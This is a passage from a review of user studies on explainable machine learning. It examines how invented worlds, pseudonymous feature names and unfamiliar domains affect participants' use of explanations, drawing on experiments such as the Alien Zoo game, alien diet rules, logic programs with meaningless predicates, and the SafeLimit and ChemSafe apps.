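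The pragmatic speakers improved overall accuracy, especially the topic speaker, but the results varied between species. Participants identified the American goldfinch 6 percent of the time from the literal speaker's claims, 52 percent from the pragmatic speaker's and 79 percent from the topic speaker's. The literal speaker's claims included a black eye and a cone-shaped bill but not the bird's yellow color. The pragmatic speaker's claims included yellow, which also fits the Wilson warbler, and only the topic speaker's added the black wings and black forehead that distinguish the two species. Participants identified the Wilson warbler least often from the topic speaker's claims, at 36 percent, compared with 44 percent for the literal speaker and 60 percent for the pragmatic speaker. Each of these figures comes from only about 32 answers, so the 16-point gap between the literal and pragmatic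 speakers could easily be chance.

Real names would have helped participants more with some species and some speakers than with others. "Goldfinch" and "scarlet tanager" suggest a colour, but "Wilson warbler" does not. Participants who read "is yellow" would probably have leaned towards the goldfinch, even when the answer was the other yellow bird. When the answer was the goldfinch, the name would have helped those who read the pragmatic or topic speaker's claims, but not those who read the literal speaker's claims, which never mentioned yellow. The speakers would then have seemed to differ partly because some of their claims happened to match a word in the answer.

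Class names that don't describe appearance do less harm. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) keeps the real names in a task where people classify the birds in ten photographs as Le Conte sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Neither name describes the bird, although "Savannah", which comes from the city in Georgia, might make some people look for dry grass in the background.

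Pseudonyms also can't stop people from recognising what they see. An experienced birdwatcher would know Bird A from its example photographs, and Teneggi and colleagues asked participants about their birdwatching experience. The problem is greater when the test shows images, because people may know the true class whatever its label. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* balanced its test items for this reason. It also gave one group uninformative explanations, much as Teneggi and colleagues included a speaker that chose claims at random.

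Teneggi and colleagues could not have renamed the colours and body parts in the same way, because "yellow belly" is useful only to someone who knows what both words mean. Participants therefore still relied on their own understanding of the claims, which sometimes led to wrong answers. The listener model identified the goldfinch every time from the pragmatic speaker's claims, while people identified it only about half the time. When the same speaker described the black and white warbler, 18 percent of answers were "pileated woodpecker", even though the claims included white underparts, which the woodpecker does not have. Teneggi and colleagues suspect that participants focused on another claim, "white throat", because the woodpecker's white throat is distinctive.

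## Invented worlds: alien meals, alien medicine and the Alien Zoo

Other researchers have kept ordinary words, as Teneggi and colleagues had to, but used them to describe invented worlds in which participants feed or treat aliens.

### Checking an alien's dinner

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented world to study what makes rule-based explanations hard to use. Participants read that a machine learning system had learned what each alien in a group liked to eat in different circumstances. For each question, they saw observations about one alien, the system's rules for that alien and a recommended meal. They then judged whether the meal fitted the rules.

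In one set of rules from the paper, the alien is sad on rainy weekends, and when sad it wants either vegetables and candy, or spices. Spinach and chocolate give it gas, which it hates. A participant who reads that it is a rainy weekend should therefore accept a dish of spices and reject spinach with chocolate. A parallel version kept the logic but replaced the circumstances with symptoms and the foods with drugs. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, in the style of rules a machine learning system might produce, so they could control exactly how complicated each set was.

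The alien setting alone would not have kept out everything participants knew. Each question introduced a new alien, which stopped participants from applying what they had learned about the previous one's tastes. Because some people know more about food than others, an on-screen dictionary listed the members of every category, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains. Participants would have found a list of strange drug names harder to handle than a list of foods, so Narayanan and colleagues made up names that shared a first letter with their class. The antibiotics, for example, were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin. Half of the recommendations fitted the rules, so a participant who always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

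Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept this checking task and added two more. In forward simulation, participants chose a meal that would satisfy the alien. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a change to one of the observations and judged whether it would change the alien's satisfaction with the recommended meal. The researchers used the same logical structure for all three tasks and changed the words. In a shorter workshop paper with the same title, Lage and colleagues mention that in pilot studies, new words were enough to make the questions look different.

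Prior knowledge doesn't help participants here, because they can't know whether this particular alien likes spices when it rains without reading the rules. There was therefore little need for a no-explanation baseline. But the rules on the screen were the whole system, so participants who applied them correctly didn't have to infer anything about a more complicated model, as they would with a feature attribution. The experiments measure how easily people can read and apply a complete and correct explanation.

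Narayanan and colleagues deliberately chose intrinsic tasks, which people can do from the explanation alone. Extrinsic tasks, such as noticing that a system is about to make a mistake, also require knowledge of the world. They write that researchers ultimately care about extrinsic tasks, but that testing them properly would require participants with similar knowledge and assumptions.

### What slowed people down

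Both studies varied the number of lines in the rules, the number of terms in each line's recommendation, and how often the same condition came up. They also varied the number of new concepts. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in later lines. The alternative version spelled out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it was needed.

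Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, and Lage and colleagues recruited 900. Each person took part in only one experiment, with either meals or medicines. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed only those who passed the practice questions, which left 452 people in the first study and 367 in the second. This excluded people who were clicking through for the money, but probably also some who found the rules hard.

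The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The 2018 figures are for the checking task, and the 2019 figures cover all three tasks.

| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
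| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added substantial time in every column. In the 2019 study, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. Repeating a condition had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in 2019. Lage and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have worked on reducing such repetition, and suggest that they would do better to shorten the rules and introduce fewer concepts. The exact times are less certain than this ranking, since an extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second.

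Accuracy barely depended on how complicated the rules were. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had asked participants to be accurate, so harder rules made them slower rather than less accurate. Counterfactual questions, however, took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and in the meals experiments the odds of answering them correctly were between about a fifth and a half as high. Participants probably had to work out the system's answer first and then check how the change affected it.

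Both teams had expected names for new concepts to help, as abbreviations do, but people were faster without them. This may be only because a named concept spreads the reasoning over two lines. But the names were also familiar words with strange meanings. Someone who reads that coughing makes it "windy" has to set aside the usual meaning of "windy", a problem that disappears when the rules spell the concept out. Lage and colleagues leave open whether how familiar a concept is matters. If it does, one of their main findings partly reflects the odd vocabulary of the alien world, and names that made sense might save people time.

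### Feeding the shubs

Players of the Alien Zoo, a browser game from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), have to discover the rules themselves, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants had the complete rules in front of them. Each player looks after a pack of small aliens called shubs and can feed them up to six leaves from each of five plants, which differ only in leaf colour. A model predicts from the meal how well the pack will do, and the pack gains or loses up to ten shubs. It starts with 20 and can't shrink below two.

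The game lasted twelve rounds. After every second round, players saw a summary of their last two meals and what happened to the pack. The control group saw only this summary. The other group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each meal, which showed a different meal that would have led to a better result. Everyone had to stay on the feedback screen for at least ten seconds.

Kuhl and colleagues wanted players without useful knowledge or mistaken beliefs, and they note that "any user is a novice when it comes to feeding aliens". They took their counterfactuals from a real model, a decision tree they had trained on artificial data, rather than using made-up explanations like those in the meals experiments.

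In Experiment 1 the shubs did better the more of plant 2 they ate, up to five leaves, but only if they also got one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Players could choose among 7⁵ = 16,807 meals, and the share that met both conditions was

(2/7) × (3/7) ≈ 12 percent.

Experiment 2 dropped the condition on plant 5, so 29 percent of meals qualified. Each experiment had 45 participants from Mechanical Turk. After excluding people who were inattentive or kept repeating an unsuccessful meal, the researchers analysed data from 39 participants in Experiment 1 (19 of them controls) and 43 in Experiment 2 (21 controls).

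In Experiment 1, no player in the control group had more than the minimum of two shubs after twelve rounds. Players who saw counterfactuals built up their packs and were significantly ahead from round 9. In the easier Experiment 2, some controls increased their packs, but the counterfactual group was ahead from round 5. The two groups took about the same time to make their decisions.

Afterwards players marked which plants had mattered and which had not, and rated the feedback from 1 to 5.

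| | Exp. 1, control | Exp. 1, counterfactuals | Exp. 2, control | Exp. 2, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants, correct out of 5 | 1.89 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Irrelevant plants, correct out of 5 | 2.42 | 3.21 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| Feedback was helpful | 1.79 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 4.68 |
| Feedback was usable | 1.21 | 3.45 | 4.05 | 4.59 |
| Feedback would help others | 3.63 | 3.35 | 3.95 | 4.41 |

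Counterfactuals significantly improved players' knowledge of the plants in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. The controls averaged 1.89, which looks worse than the 2.5 expected from random marking. Some of them may have marked no plants, which would score 2 because two of the five plants were irrelevant. In Experiment 2, everyone in the counterfactual group recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57 percent of the controls, a difference that isn't visible in the total scores.

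In both experiments, players who saw counterfactuals found their feedback more helpful and more usable than controls did, but the groups did not differ significantly on whether they thought it would help other people. Kuhl and colleagues were surprised that the controls in Experiment 1 thought others would benefit from feedback that had not helped them. They suggest that these players may have blamed themselves for doing badly.

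A player could grow a large pack without understanding the rules, because each counterfactual was itself a better meal that the player could remember and serve in the next round. Experiment 2 fits this explanation quite well, since the counterfactual group had much larger packs but gave hardly more correct answers about the plants. In Experiment 1, however, the counterfactual group did learn more about the plants. A few final rounds without feedback would have shown how much of the advantage came from copying counterfactuals.

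An invented world may still have an advantage over bare letters. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their result with a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues, in which people worked with features called A, B and C and did no better with counterfactual-style explanations than with none. The shubs give players a goal, and players can try out what they have just learned during the game, whereas Lim's participants saw all the explanations before taking a test. The two studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell whether the alien setting explains the different results.

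### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Four months before these experiments, the same researchers had used a version of the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), all players saw counterfactuals, and the question was how far these should stay from the meal the player had chosen. The closest counterfactual to a meal *x* is the meal *x*′ that minimises

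ℓ(*h*(*x*′), *y*′) + *C* · θ(*x*′, *x*),

where *h* is the model and *y*′ is the result the player would have liked. The first term penalises meals that miss this result, and the second penalises meals that are very different from *x*. The constant *C* sets the balance between the two.

This method can produce combinations that never occur in reality. Many researchers therefore add a plausibility constraint, which limits *x*′ to a set of realistic cases. Kuhl and colleagues used the meals in the model's training data as this set, and made the data sparse enough for the two methods to give different answers. They expected players to learn more from plausible counterfactuals, because seeing typical meals should give a better picture of the data.

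Contrary to expectation, the players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended with larger packs than those who saw plausible ones. The analysis included 74 of the 100 players, 40 in the first group and 34 in the second. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds. Both groups were about equally fast, identified the plants about equally well and gave similar ratings. For example, their average ratings of whether the feedback had helped were 3.70 and 3.64.

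Kuhl and colleagues think the invented setting may explain this. A player who has never fed a shub doesn't know which meals are typical, so a meal from the training data seems no more realistic than any other. The closest counterfactual at least resembles what the player just did. It may also be easier to understand, or motivate players by showing them how narrowly they missed.

A few players with enormous packs may also have produced this result. In this version, the model's prediction multiplied the size of the pack, which could double in a single round, so a pack of 10 could grow to 320 in five rounds. The researchers switched to adding and subtracting shubs in the later experiments because they had realised that a few such players could drive an effect. Those players would produce a difference that shows up only in the last two rounds, as this one does. Kuhl and colleagues call the effect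 relatively small and want to see it confirmed in larger studies.

### Alien patients

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also uses aliens as patients. The researchers first ran simulated user studies, with small decision trees in place of people, to predict which properties of an explanation would help with which task, and then tested these predictions on human participants. The researchers chose aliens over a realistic topic such as house prices because people know different amounts about houses. They also removed every mention of AI and presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", because people differ in how much they trust AI.

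The explanations were feature attributions. In forward simulation, participants saw an alien's measurements and had to say whether the alien was healthy or sick. One of the printed examples has these values:

| Measurement | Value out of 100 | Score in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 |
| Glow level | 40 | −1 |
| Antenna length | 20 | 0.6 |
| Hearing score | 100 | 0.5 |

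Participants learned that a negative score meant that higher values were worse for the alien's health, but nobody told them how to reach a diagnosis. A good method is to multiply each measurement by its score and add up the results:

0.9 × (−0.13) + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

The sum is above zero, so the answer would be "healthy". In the counterfactual simulation task, one measurement had changed and participants said whether the alien's risk score would rise or fall. In a third task, they judged whether a doctor had illegally used the alien's glow in a diagnosis.

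Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant studied ten examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy and then answered 30 test questions. Different groups received explanations with different properties. A faithful explanation reproduces the model's behaviour near the case being explained, a robust one changes little between similar cases, and a sparse one has few nonzero scores.

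The simulations had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation, and Nofshin and colleagues confirmed seven of them with the full sample. For instance, faithful explanations were best for catching the use of glow. The researchers confirmed 13 when they included only the better-performing half of each group. Each group had about ten people, so that result is based on about five people per group, selected because they did well.

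The written strategies are rare evidence of how people use an explanation in a world they know nothing about. One researcher sorted them into types, and an answer could count as more than one type.

| Strategy | Did it use the explanation? | People |
|---|---|---|
| Made up logical rules from the examples | no | 16 |
| Had no strategy | no | 16 |
| Multiplied measurements by scores and added them up | yes | 15 |
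| Decided on normal ranges for the measurements | no | 11 |
| Looked at the highest or lowest measurements | no | 9 |
| Checked whether the score for glow was zero | yes | 9 |
| Compared the direction of the change with the sign of the score | yes | 8 |
| Five other strategies | varied | 4 each |

Altogether, the researchers counted 36 reasonable uses of the explanation and 44 strategies that ignored it. One participant who relied on normal ranges wrote, "Glow is typically between 10-60; outside of this the alien is unhealthy." Another decided that an alien with a core temperature of 40 or more needed a glow level of 40 or less.

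No measurement had a range outside which every alien was sick. In the function behind the diagnoses, an alien's health depended on whether one measurement was above or below 50, and another measurement determined which one counted. The participant may have taken the numbers 10 and 60 from the ten examples. But the idea that a healthy body keeps its measurements from going too high or too low is familiar from human medicine, where it applies to temperature, pulse and blood pressure. We can't tell from the answers which source mattered more, since everyone had seen examples before writing anything down. In either case, people had formed theories about alien health and used them in place of the explanation.

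In the counterfactual task, some participants ignored their robust explanations, worked out from the examples which measurements raised or lowered the risk, and did well. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that these explanations were easy to ignore because they hardly changed from one alien to the next. An invented world prevents people from answering from experience, but they can still learn from examples, and a high score doesn't show whether they did that or used the explanation. Every group in this study received an explanation, so there is no baseline for how well participants would have done with the examples alone.

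### Beliefs that survive the invention

For their later experiments, Kuhl and colleagues changed the game so that plant 2 stopped helping at six leaves. They wanted to prevent players from succeeding simply by feeding as much of it as possible. They evidently expected people to assume that more food is better, a sensible assumption about any animal, even though they describe their setting as free of prior beliefs.

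The earlier version had no such protection. According to the published rule, the pack grew with the amount of plant 2 as long as the meal contained one or two leaves of plant 4 *or* at least four leaves of plant 5. A player who served six leaves of everything would have met this condition by accident and also got the most growth from plant 2. If the decision tree had learned the rule properly, this player would have had the highest growth available from the first round without reading any counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues don't report how many players did this. They assigned players to groups at random, so the strategy should not have favoured either kind of counterfactual, but any use of it made pack size a poorer measure of what players had learned.

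Participants bring more specific beliefs to alien patients. Glow, antenna length and "neural sync" mean nothing in human medicine, but the same lists include core temperature, pulse rate and skin moisture. In the example counterfactual question that Nofshin and colleagues print, an alien's core temperature has dropped, and the explanation gives temperature a strongly positive effect on risk, so the risk score falls. A participant who thinks of a fever coming down would give the same answer without reading the explanation. A participant who relied on medical knowledge in the same way for pulse rate would probably go wrong, because someone who had worked out the pattern reported that a faster pulse meant a *lower* risk. Replacing core temperature with something like antenna colour would have removed this cue with almost no drawback.

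A baseline with neither explanations nor solved examples would show how much such cues matter. None of the alien studies included one, although the control group in the first Alien Zoo experiment comes close. These players could rely on their assumptions about feeding animals and on twelve rounds of trial and error, and all of them ended up with the smallest possible pack. Their assumptions about food did not help them in that version of the game.

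A drawback of invented worlds is that they make every participant a novice. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system. They cite one psychological theory that people find a scenario plausible if it fits what they already know. Players could not judge whether a meal was typical for shubs, but a loan officer can easily tell an ordinary application from a bizarre one. In a bank, plausible counterfactuals might therefore work better than the closest ones, even if the zoo result is correct. Features are also easier to change in the game, because a player can adjust one plant and leave the others alone, while a loan applicant's income usually affects their savings too.

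Chen and colleagues' second theorem implies that checking a system for mistakes is even harder to study with aliens. If the rules recommend Adenon for an alien's sore throat, participants can confirm that the recommendation follows from the rules, but they can't object that the drug is dangerous. Lage and colleagues say the next things to study are finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model. They write that participants in such studies would need a similar level of grounding in the domain, enough to judge whether a recommendation is safe.

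## Experiments that change only the names or the familiarity of the domain

The alien studies put all their participants in invented worlds, so they can't show how much the invented setting affected the results. Researchers need two versions of the same task that differ only in how familiar the material is to measure that effect.

### Fathers, mothers, q1 and q2

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, compared meaningful and meaningless names in logic programs. Their field, inductive logic programming, builds systems that learn such programs from examples. They call a name public if everyone in the group being studied already knows what it means, and private if not. The program for one family relationship looks like this with each kind of name:

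| Public names | Private names |
|---|---|
| `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).` | `p(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).` |
| `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).` | `p(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).` |

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and". In the top line, X is p of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y. The bottom line adds the mother's father, so p means "grandfather". Students had to work this out in both versions, because the researchers always called the relationship p. In the private version, the people in the family tree also had meaningless names.

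The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of these programs. They worked through programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, and answered seven questions about each, such as whether p(bill, bob) is true.

Average scores were higher with public names for all four programs. The advantage was about one and a half questions for grandfather (*p* = 0.03) and one question for great-grandparent (*p* = 0.069). Only the grandfather result was significant, and one significant result in four tests is weak evidence. That result also depended on whether the program included an extra rule, p1, which meant "parent". The effect of the names differed by 2.5 questions between the versions with and without p1, so public names could have helped only a little, if at all, in one of them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility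 of Rule-based Models* (2018) also points out that public names did not consistently save time.

If public names did help, they did so by making the explanation easier to use. Someone who reads "father of a father" can think "grandfather" and look for grandfathers, while someone who reads "q1 of a q1" has to keep track of two arbitrary symbols. Prior knowledge alone could not have given participants the answers, because nobody can know whether Bill is p of Bob without reading the program and looking at the tree. A researcher who removes familiar names to keep out prior knowledge would then also make the explanation harder to use.

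Some students recovered the domain by inventing their own names for the relationships. In a pilot study with 16 more experienced programmers at Imperial College London, about a third made notes, some of which showed that they had named the relationships before answering the questions. Thirteen of the 16 answered everything correctly, and public names gave this group no advantage. In the main study, most students with private names also described p as a family relationship when asked what it meant, although one wrote that "X and Y are connected via an internode". Students could still recognize the domain from the structure of the tree and the rules.

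Students who named the relationship correctly also scored higher. For grandfather, they scored 6.68 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for those who got the name wrong. But telling students to name the relationship before answering the questions did not generally raise their scores, so finding the right name may be more a result of understanding the program than a cause of it.

Members of the same team later disguised the grandparent program more thoroughly, as an invented chemistry problem about exothermic reactions. They asked 22 students to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. Guessing would have given about 3, so many of them had probably chosen "don't know". After reading the rules they averaged 5.24, and a separate group that had the rules from the start averaged 4.33. The students had little prior knowledge to draw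 on, so the benefit of the explanation was easy to see. The researchers did not also test a version with family names, so the experiment can't show whether the disguise made the rules harder to apply.

### Drink-driving and chemical safety

Most people have some idea of how much a person can drink before driving. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal limit. The app applies a standard formula to the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach is full. Participants predicted the app's decisions in 40 cases, seeing the correct answer after each, then in 40 new cases without feedback. Half of the cases were over the limit.

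During the first 40 cases, one group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. A second group read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

Across both phases, participants predicted 63.6 percent of decisions correctly with counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent with causal explanations and 59.0 percent with none. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanations was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), and it was fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The control group's baseline of 59.0 percent combines what people already believed about alcohol with what they learned from the feedback. All groups showed some learning in the second phase, becoming more accurate on questions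 about gender and stomach fullness but not on questions about weight, units or time. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation.

Warren and colleagues used only this familiar domain. Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin then created a second app, ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. They kept the cases and the logic of SafeLimit and changed the names and units:

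| SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | Occupational exposure limit (ppm) |
| Units of alcohol | pH |
| Drinking time (minutes) | Exposure duration (minutes) |
| Gender (male or female) | Air pollution rating (e-01 or e-00) |
| Stomach (full or empty) | PNEC rating (EC10 or EC50) |

The chemical version doesn't remove all prior knowledge, since most people would guess that longer exposure to a chemical is more dangerous. Participants studied 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, then judged 16 new cases on their own. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. The researchers reversed every decision and explanation in two experiments so that, for instance, drinking less put people over the limit. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's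 decisions.

| Participants | App | Task | Drink-driving | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | normal | predict the app | 66% | 56% |
| 173 | normal | decide for themselves | 63% | 57% |
| 184 | reversed | predict the app | 42% | 52% |
| 186 | reversed | decide for themselves | 43% | 53% |

Participants who predicted the app's decisions did 10 points better in the familiar domain when the app was normal, and 10 points worse when it was reversed. They were more confident in the familiar domain with both versions, even when they did worse than chance.

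The results for the reversed app show how little people learned from the cases. Disagreeing with the reversed app meant giving the normal app's answer. After 16 cases that contradicted common sense, participants still gave the normal app's answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those who had studied the normal app. The cases and explanations together therefore made a difference of only 8 points. If the two apps shifted answers equally in opposite directions, people would have given the normal app's answer about 62 percent of the time from prior knowledge alone.

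The Dublin experiments don't settle whether explanations help more in an unfamiliar domain, because every participant received explanations, either counterfactual or causal. People predicted what the app would do equally well with either type. Counterfactuals had a small advantage when people made their own decisions after studying the normal app. Familiarity made no significant difference to the comparison in any of the four experiments. Warren and colleagues included a group without explanations but didn't test an unfamiliar domain, and an experiment would need both to answer the question.

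### Manhattan prices divided by ten

The chemical app replaced everything people knew about the original domain, whereas *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) changed only the general level of prices.

In their first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some of these participants could see its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

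People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Seeing a formula made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model overpriced a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it counted every bathroom at full value, and participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price.

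People who don't know New York might hesitate to disagree with a model about its prices. In a second experiment with 750 new participants, the researchers therefore divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical American levels. The main results were the same: people again guessed the model's predictions best with the two-feature formula, but followed them no more closely with it, and they corrected the model's overestimate of one apartment's price less when they could see a formula. The second experiment did not reproduce a minor result found with New York prices, where people reported slightly more confidence (0.25 on a five-point scale) in the two-feature model with a visible formula than in the eight-feature model without one.

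The rescaling rules out unfamiliar price levels as the reason for the main results, but it provides little evidence about the effect of renaming features. The features kept their names, and participants in both experiments knew that larger apartments cost more. Even the price levels may have been somewhat familiar by the test, because everyone had already practised on ten apartments and seen their sale prices.

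The knowledge that remained made participants worse at one task and better at another. People who couldn't see the formula underestimated the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants assumed that the model would also take the odd layout into account, the kind of projection that Yang and colleagues found with image classifiers. But knowing that the layout was odd also helped people see that the model's price was too high. With renamed features, participants would have had no reason to expect a lower price and no way to notice the mistake.

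A third experiment, with 999 people and the original New York prices, recorded what participants believed before they saw the model. This made it possible to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. A final estimate close to the model's prediction can come from a person who was persuaded or from one who already agreed, and the weight of advice tells these two apart. It did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with a visible formula and the eight-feature model without one.

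In a pilot study, participants gave their first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the two-feature formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected all twelve first estimates before they mentioned the model.

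In that experiment, people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the overpriced apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people looked more closely at each apartment because they had given their own estimates first. A fourth experiment supports this idea, because a warning about unusual layouts also removed the difference. Recording prior knowledge can therefore change how people use a model. The questions that only one group answered before the income task may have had the same effect.

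### Telling belief from memory

Renaming features can lower scores by preventing participants from using helpful beliefs about the domain, which is the purpose of the control. It can also lower them by making the material harder to remember and think about, and this side effect could make a good explanation look useless.

The reversed apps offer a way to separate the two. Let *B* be the number of points people gain when their beliefs point to the app's decision, and *M* the number they gain because familiar names are easier to work with. If reversing the app turns the first gain into an equal loss and leaves the second unchanged, the advantage of the familiar domain should be

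normal app: *B* + *M*,

reversed app: −*B* + *M*.

For predictions of the app's decisions, these advantages were 10 and −10 points, which gives *B* = 10 and *M* = 0. For people's own decisions, they were 6 and −10 points, which gives *B* = 8 and *M* = −2. By these estimates, beliefs rather than easier names explain the whole difference between the drink-driving and chemical apps. The published test statistics imply a standard error of a little over one point for the first estimate of *M*, so easier names are unlikely to help by more than about four points.

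One reason for caution about this result is that the normal and reversed apps appeared in separate experiments with different participants. Rules that contradict common sense may also be harder to remember, which would hide some of the benefit of familiar names. Most importantly, people learned so little about the chemical app, scoring only 2 to 7 points above chance, that bad names could not have reduced their learning by much. Names could have more effect in the logic programs because students had to combine several rules to reach an answer.

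A more direct test would use neutral names that are easy to remember. In the income task, one group could see "education" and "age", another "feature A" and "feature B", and a third "maple score" and "river score", with the same scale for all three. The difference in results between the real names and the invented names would mostly reflect beliefs, and the difference between the invented names and the letters would reflect memory. Researchers would need to check the invented names beforehand, since a name like "gold score" would suggest a high income. Narayanan and colleagues did something similar with their invented drug names.

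Experiments can also keep familiar words but combine them in ways that make no sense. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) did this with a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Some rules were realistic, such as one requiring doctors to have a medical degree. Others mixed up the parts of realistic rules, and the rest used arbitrary or nonsense content. The language model Chinchilla found both the realistic and the mixed-up rules easier than the arbitrary and nonsense ones. Familiar words therefore seem to have helped the model even when the rule wasn't believable, although people may respond differently. A study of explanations could swap feature names in the same way, as long as the values didn't reveal the swap.

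Each set of names also needs a group that sees no explanations. If renaming only removes beliefs, scores without explanations should fall towards chance, which leaves more room for explanations to help. If renaming also strains memory, the gain from explanations may shrink, because people have more trouble using what they read. That strain could be why explanations did not help in Brian Lim and colleagues' experiment with features A, B and C, although those explanations may just have been poor.

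The strain should also grow with the number of features. Even with real names, people who saw all eight coefficients of the apartment model were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw no formula. The two anonymous features in the income experiment are probably easy enough to keep apart, but eight would be much harder. Researchers could test whether memory is part of the problem by letting half of the participants take notes, as the Imperial College students did without being asked. If it is, notes should raise scores more with anonymous names than with real ones.

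## Studies of text and images, where features cannot simply be renamed

Renaming works on tabular data because a feature's name is separate from its value. If "education" becomes "feature A" in a census record, the record still contains the value 0.85. In a film review, the features are the words themselves, so replacing each word with a label, such as "word 17" for "awful", would make the review unreadable. In a photograph, the features are pixels, which have no names to replace.

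In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 university students inferred the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten words that an explanation method had picked out of each. They were right 83 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the method, not counting reviews they found neutral or couldn't decide about. The researchers used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the model's prediction always matched the true sentiment. A student who reads "awful" and "boring" will call the review negative without knowing whether the model relied on those words. A method that ignored the model and picked out emotional adjectives would probably have done well too.

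With images, researchers can at least rename the classes. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted which of two labels a classifier had given to a photograph. Some saw the real class names, while others saw "Category A" and "Category B" next to example photographs. People who saw the real names did slightly better, both on images the classifier got right and on images it got wrong. If the names had been a source of prior knowledge, they should have helped people on the first kind of image and misled them on the second. Participants could see what was in the photograph whether or not they were given the real names.

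Researchers who work with text and images have therefore left the input alone and changed the model, the test items or the task.

### A model that answers with the question's last word

In the main experiment by González and colleagues, people read a question and a short Wikipedia passage, then marked the words they thought a model had given as its answer. The two models were both based on BERT, an early language model. The researchers had trained the good model to answer properly, and it got about 75 percent of the study's questions right. They had trained the odd model to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. If the question asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the odd model should answer "recorded" rather than "9th century". It was right about 15 percent of the time.

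The 123 participants answered 35 questions each and saw the model's real answer after every one. Some saw no explanations, while others saw the ten words scored highest by one of two feature attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how much a tiny change in each word would change the output. Integrated gradients add up such measurements along a path from an empty input to the real one, which gives them better theoretical properties. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's answer and how often they matched the true one. It leaves out the first 15 questions, which González and colleagues treated as practice.

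| | Good model's answer | True answer | Odd model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 45% | 46% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 81% | 69% | 6% |

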